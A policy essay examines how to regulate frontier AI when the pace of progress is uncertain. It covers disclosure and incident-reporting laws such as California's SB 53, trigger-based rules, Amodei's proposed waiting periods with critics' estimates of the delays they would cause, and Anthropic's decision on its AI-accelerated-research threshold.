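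The tobacco comparison also fits the AI industry badly. Tobacco companies said their product was safe, while the companies that make the most advanced AI models have often warned about them, and Anthropic and OpenAI now say theirs may become extremely dangerous. Slowdown claims have come more often from investors, officials and academics than from these companies. Outsiders can also test a released model within hours, whereas the harm from smoking took decades to appear.

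Secrecy could make the comparison more apt in future. The most powerful models are now inside companies, where outsiders cannot test them. If a company told legislators that progress had stalled while its own measurements showed an acceleration, only its staff, auditors or internal documents could reveal the deception. Such documents might not exist, because lawyers advise companies against writing down dangers, as Casper and his co-authors point out, since opponents can use the documents in court. The tobacco industry's most damaging papers also took decades to become public, so the lack of similar papers about AI is only modest evidence that nobody has been deceiving the public.

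### Results of the tests

| Speaker | Date | Audience | Claim about pace | Policy sought | Audience test | Reversal test | Cost test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen and Horowitz | November 2024 | Podcast listeners | Models are reaching the same ceiling | Policies that help startups | No contradiction with their statement four days earlier | See April 2026 | Unclear, because a ceiling would help some of their investments and hurt others |
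| Andreessen | April 2026 | Podcast listeners, mainly AI engineers | Scaling laws will continue | None in these remarks; his firm favours regulating uses, not development | Too long after 2024 to compare | Forecast reversed, but the firm's approach had stayed the same | Large investments, but spread across conflicting outcomes |
| Sacks | August 2025 | Followers on X | There is no rapid takeoff | None in the post, which praised competition | No contradictory statement at the time | Does not apply, because his view did not clearly reverse | No relevant sacrifice |
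| Sacks | January 2026 | Business leaders at Davos | America could lose the AI race; no clear claim about pace | Fewer state AI laws | Compatible with August | Does not apply | No relevant sacrifice |
| Altman | May 2025 | US Senate committee | Progress will be rapid | One set of national rules | Agrees with his public post of November 2024 | Does not apply | No clear evidence |
| Anthropic and Amodei | November 2026 | Investors and policymakers | AI is speeding up AI development | Pauses before new models help build the next | Both audiences heard much the same account | Does not apply | Unclear, because the rules could help or hurt the company |
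| Center for AI Policy | November 2024 and later | Congress and the public | Even slow progress leaves little time; later, progress is accelerating | Safety legislation soon | No contradictory pair | Policy stayed the same, as the Center openly argued it should | No clear evidence |

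## Rules that do not depend on predicting the pace

Many people in these debates want the same policy whether AI progress is fast or slow. Legislators who distrust every forecast can look for rules that would protect the public if AI improves quickly and impose little burden if it stalls.

The second International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 experts led by Yoshua Bengio published in February 2026, explains why such rules would be useful. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve quickly but evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Governments that act early may entrench ineffective measures, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Acting on limited evidence could also hold back innovation, as Wiggin, a British law firm, notes in its summary. Unlike Collingridge's dilemma, this one gets easier if evidence arrives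 sooner, and governments can help produce that evidence.

### Disclosure and incident reporting

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill, was one of the group's three leaders. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025) argued that legislators need not wait for harm before acting, because experiments, modelling and the history of other industries also count as evidence. The group was unsure whether the most extreme warnings about AI were right, but thought inaction would have very serious consequences if they were. It recommended that developers disclose how they test and secure their models, that the law protect whistleblowers and outside researchers, and that governments collect reports of AI incidents, as they do for aviation.

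SB 53 turned much of this into law for the largest developers. They must report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury within 24 hours. They must also submit summaries of the risks from internal models every three months, unless they choose another reasonable schedule. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

If progress stalls, developers pay for reports that few people need, which is a small expense for companies of this size. The reports may arrive too late to help if progress speeds up, because developers usually report an incident after it has happened. SB 53 also doesn't require the state to act on the reports. Reports of near misses are more useful because they can reveal a problem before it causes a disaster.

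Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, proposes a more specific disclosure in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026). Companies would report how much of their computing power goes to AI research, safety research and serving customers, and outside auditors would check the figures. These reports would not slow companies down, but he argues that nearly every rule restricting AI research would be unenforceable without them, since a company could do the forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors.

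### Testing, updating and expiry

Governments can also test models themselves, which is close to what Leicht recommended in 2024. If progress stalls, taxpayers bear the cost, which is low. Britain founded its AI Security Institute in 2023 with £100 million. That is roughly a thousandth of the $131 billion that Anthropic had on hand in October 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

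Rapid progress makes testing harder. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for METR that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure. Testers also need access to the strongest models, which companies can refuse unless a law requires it.

A legislature can let regulators update the numbers in a law. The European Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold and add other indicators of capability, unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, a period they can extend by another three. California's regulators have less power under SB 53. Starting in 2027, the Department of Technology can recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them.

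If AI progress stalls while chips get cheaper, small developers will have to comply with the law because nobody has raised the threshold. If progress speeds up, even six months may be too long to wait for an update, and a new threshold won't help if the progress comes from something it doesn't measure. Opponents of regulation also worry about the power to update, because officials could extend the law to more companies without another vote in the legislature.

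Expiry dates limit the damage from a mistake, but only if legislators let laws expire. Congress set 16 of the Patriot Act's surveillance provisions to lapse at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. An AI law could instead lapse too soon if it came up for renewal during a plateau, because complacent legislators might let it expire just before progress resumed. If progress sped up, the law might be out of date long before it expired.

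### How a trigger-based rule works

A trigger-based rule imposes duties only when a stated capability or event is observed. A city might decide in advance to close a flood barrier when the river reaches four metres. People who expect a dry winter can agree to this as readily as people who expect a flood, because the barrier stays open unless the river gets that high.

For AI, the trigger might be a model's ability to help an amateur make a biological weapon, and the duty might be to keep the model off the market until its safeguards improve. Many AI companies have written rules like this for themselves. According to the International AI Safety Report, 12 companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025. A comment on the report, in a press release carried by the Australian news agency AAP, welcomed these "if-then" commitments but called risk management frameworks "still immature, with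 limited quantitative benchmarks".

If progress stalls below the trigger, developers pay only for the measurements. That makes a trigger-based rule look like the best solution to the evidence dilemma, but it works only if someone can tell when AI has crossed the trigger and enough time remains to act. If safeguards take too long to put in place, the decision has to rest on a forecast, as it does for the operators of a flood barrier that takes six hours to close.

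### Amodei's proposals

In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complained that no one knew what "pacing" would mean in practice. He expected governments to try it anyway, and to adopt a flawed version if nobody had prepared a better one.

The sequel, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, came out on 30 November and was much more specific. He again rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Instead he outlined a law for companies at or near the frontier, with five elements:

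- Developers would assess the risks of each frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or testers they license, would test the models, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee.
- Developers would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve future models.
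- A qualified agency would block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

The wait would last "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", and the agency could lengthen it substantially. Amodei wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor, which builds the next, without any person understanding the process. AI companies already use models for mundane parts of their research, so he needs to draw a line between that use and full recursive self-improvement. He also wants states to remain free to pass stronger laws in most areas, and companies to stay liable for harm even if they follow the rules.

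Anthropic immediately adopted a shorter wait of 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model for research on improving capabilities, though it may use it for safety and security. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Michael Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic also postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, began moving more than 100 additional technical staff to safety and security, and paused general releases of new frontier models until it had better tools for detecting misuse. Amodei called these steps experiments and said the waiting period could grow (*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, The Straits Times, 2026).

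Terry wrote in the conservative National Review that the proposals had met a chilly reception outside Anthropic (*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, 2026). Sacks's charge of regulatory capture fits that description, but the overall response was more mixed. OpenAI's leaders published an essay the same day calling for shared limits on capability. The essay proposed no role for government and no way to enforce the limits (Parekh, *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, 2026).

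In September, Karpf (2026) argued in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the AI industry should not police itself, and that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. The November plan partly addresses this because an agency would make the decisions. But an agency that depends on the companies for expertise and information could still defer to them.

### How much time a wait would buy

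Several critics who share Amodei's worries think the wait is far too short. A developer doesn't stop work during the wait, because its researchers can still use the previous model. Suppose the new model would make research *r* times as fast as the old one does. A wait of *w* days then costs

w × (1 − 1/r)

days of progress at the new speed. If the new model makes research 25 percent faster, a 60-day wait costs 12 days. If it doubles the speed, the wait costs 30 days. Each new model adds another delay, and the delays also slow the arrival of later models.

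Lifland and two other researchers have estimated the total with the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. The figures come from Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) and Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026):

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
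|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months, for a wait of 60 to 90 days | 3.5 to 5 months, for a wait of 60 to 90 days | 126 days |

These estimates agree partly because they use the same model, and Lifland stresses that his are very uncertain. They fall well short of the "extra year or two" Amodei had hoped to gain. Lifland's figures also assume the wait applies to every small improvement. Amodei would apply it only to models with "significantly greater" capabilities, so a developer could double capability by training four models, each 19 percent better than the last, without any step looking significant.

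The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström was harsher about Anthropic's own wait. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares Amodei to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour in fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow down to 85. Häggström assumes that six more generations of Claude will follow once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would add up to only 84 days, even if research stopped completely during each one. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months, which could have a substantial effect if the longer waits stopped more of the work.

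Lifland still called the longer wait a good first step, and supported Amodei's proposals on risk assessment, testing and evaluators. His main disagreement was about how long safety research will take. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years, longer than the American lead over China, so the two countries would probably need an agreement. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, had argued in October that the United States has a large enough advantage to slow down, with about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. That advantage matters more as AI does more of the research. But the argument holds only if export controls preserve the advantage while American companies wait.

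### Braking before the cliff

Amodei's capability thresholds have drawn a different objection. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticises rules that let a company use a model only if it can convince auditors that the model is safe. He compares them to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge. Even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is, the brakes may work less well than expected.

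Westover adds that nobody yet knows how to show convincingly that a very capable model is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgement, under heavy pressure to let development continue, and might approve dangerous models. He also points out that the rule gives companies a reason to avoid tests that might reveal dangerous behaviour, and that it could hold up safe models for too long.

For now, Westover would prefer restrictions that apply without any finding of danger, such as forbidding companies to use models less than six months old for AI research. Such a rule is much easier to enforce because people can agree on a model's age more easily than on its safety. But he has to justify it with his view that incidents such as the Hugging Face attack already show that developing AI at full speed is unsafe. People who disagree would see no reason to accept the rule.

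### Anthropic's threshold decision

Anthropic's own policy shows how difficult it is to keep forecasts out of a trigger. The policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated research, which Anthropic can meet in two ways. A model could be able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or Anthropic could "observe or expect" the pace of AI progress to double. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains the conditions for a doubling:

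1. Anthropic makes as much progress in one year as it would make in two years at the baseline pace.
2. It is plausible that AI's contribution to research accounts for a substantial part of the increase.
3. If the trend continues, the acceleration is likely to become even greater.

The third condition is a forecast. The baseline is also partly hypothetical because it includes the pace Anthropic would have expected without significant help from AI. So Anthropic would have to guess about progress even if it relied only on results it had already observed.

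In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the report was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa 2026). In it, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR used the private figures to calculate an acceleration of 1.97, which is 1.5 percent below the threshold of 2, a smaller difference than anyone can measure in research. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the July models had not reached the threshold.

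Anthropic changed its public position over two weeks that autumn. Its securities filing of 26 October warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 9 November it published a document saying that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The next day it said that it had met the threshold, citing its expectations and overall progress rather than its current models. The last two statements are compatible because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

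Anthropic had a good reason to count expectations, because benchmarks show how fast research was going when a company built its models, not how fast it is going now. Suppose a developer releases a model every three months and needs four models to be confident of a new trend. If its research pace has doubled, it will make two years of progress at the old pace before it can confirm the change. A rule that requires that confirmation will apply too late to affect any of that work.

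But relying on forecasts meant that outsiders could not check Anthropic's decision, because METR could not publish the company's forecasts for future models. The filing also did not say which models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Someone who expects AI to plateau soon could conclude from the same published evidence that Anthropic had not met the threshold. The trigger was supposed to avoid the dispute over the pace of AI, but people who disagree about the pace can still disagree about whether the trigger has occurred.

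Anthropic's decision had fairly mild consequences. Its policy calls for closer monitoring of staff and AI systems, more security research and reports that outsiders review. It also recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to alone. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to expect acceleration. Mowshowitz interprets its October filing to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless AI takes over much of its research. Investors might therefore have welcomed the news that it had met the threshold.

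A law that imposed a costly wait would reverse this incentive. If the duty to wait depended on what a developer expected, the developer could save money by predicting slow progress. Regulators would have to decide whether each prediction was sincere, while the developer held most of the evidence. They could instead make their own forecasts, or apply the duty unless the developer shows that progress has not accelerated. Either would be an improvement, but regulators would still be relying on someone's forecast, and a developer whose progress had stalled would have to pay to prove it.

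### Whether these rules are neutral

A rule is neutral about the pace of AI if someone who expects a plateau and someone who expects a takeoff can both reasonably support it. Disclosure rules come closest, but opponents reply that reporting duties still cost money and tend to grow. California's experience partly supports them. Within a year of SB 53 taking effect, OpenAI was asking for stronger safeguards and the state was planning mandatory safety standards. But this happened while AI progress was speeding up, which is when an adaptable law should become stricter. California has not yet shown that it would relax the law if progress stalled.

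Supporters of stronger rules say that reports and observed triggers may come too late. This objection is convincing if AI can become dangerous within a few months, but much weaker if the change takes several years. Judging it therefore requires a forecast of the pace of AI progress, which these rules were meant to avoid.

The waiting period is closer to neutral than its critics suggest, because its effect depends on how much better each new model is. If progress stalls, *r* is close to 1 and people lose almost nothing by waiting. They would also lose little under Westover's six-month rule, since the older models would be nearly as good as the new ones. Both rules do the most harm if AI is improving quickly and safely, because they would delay useful things such as new medicines. So people who expect a plateau have little reason to oppose a waiting period, while people who expect rapid progress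 still have to decide how dangerous it will be.
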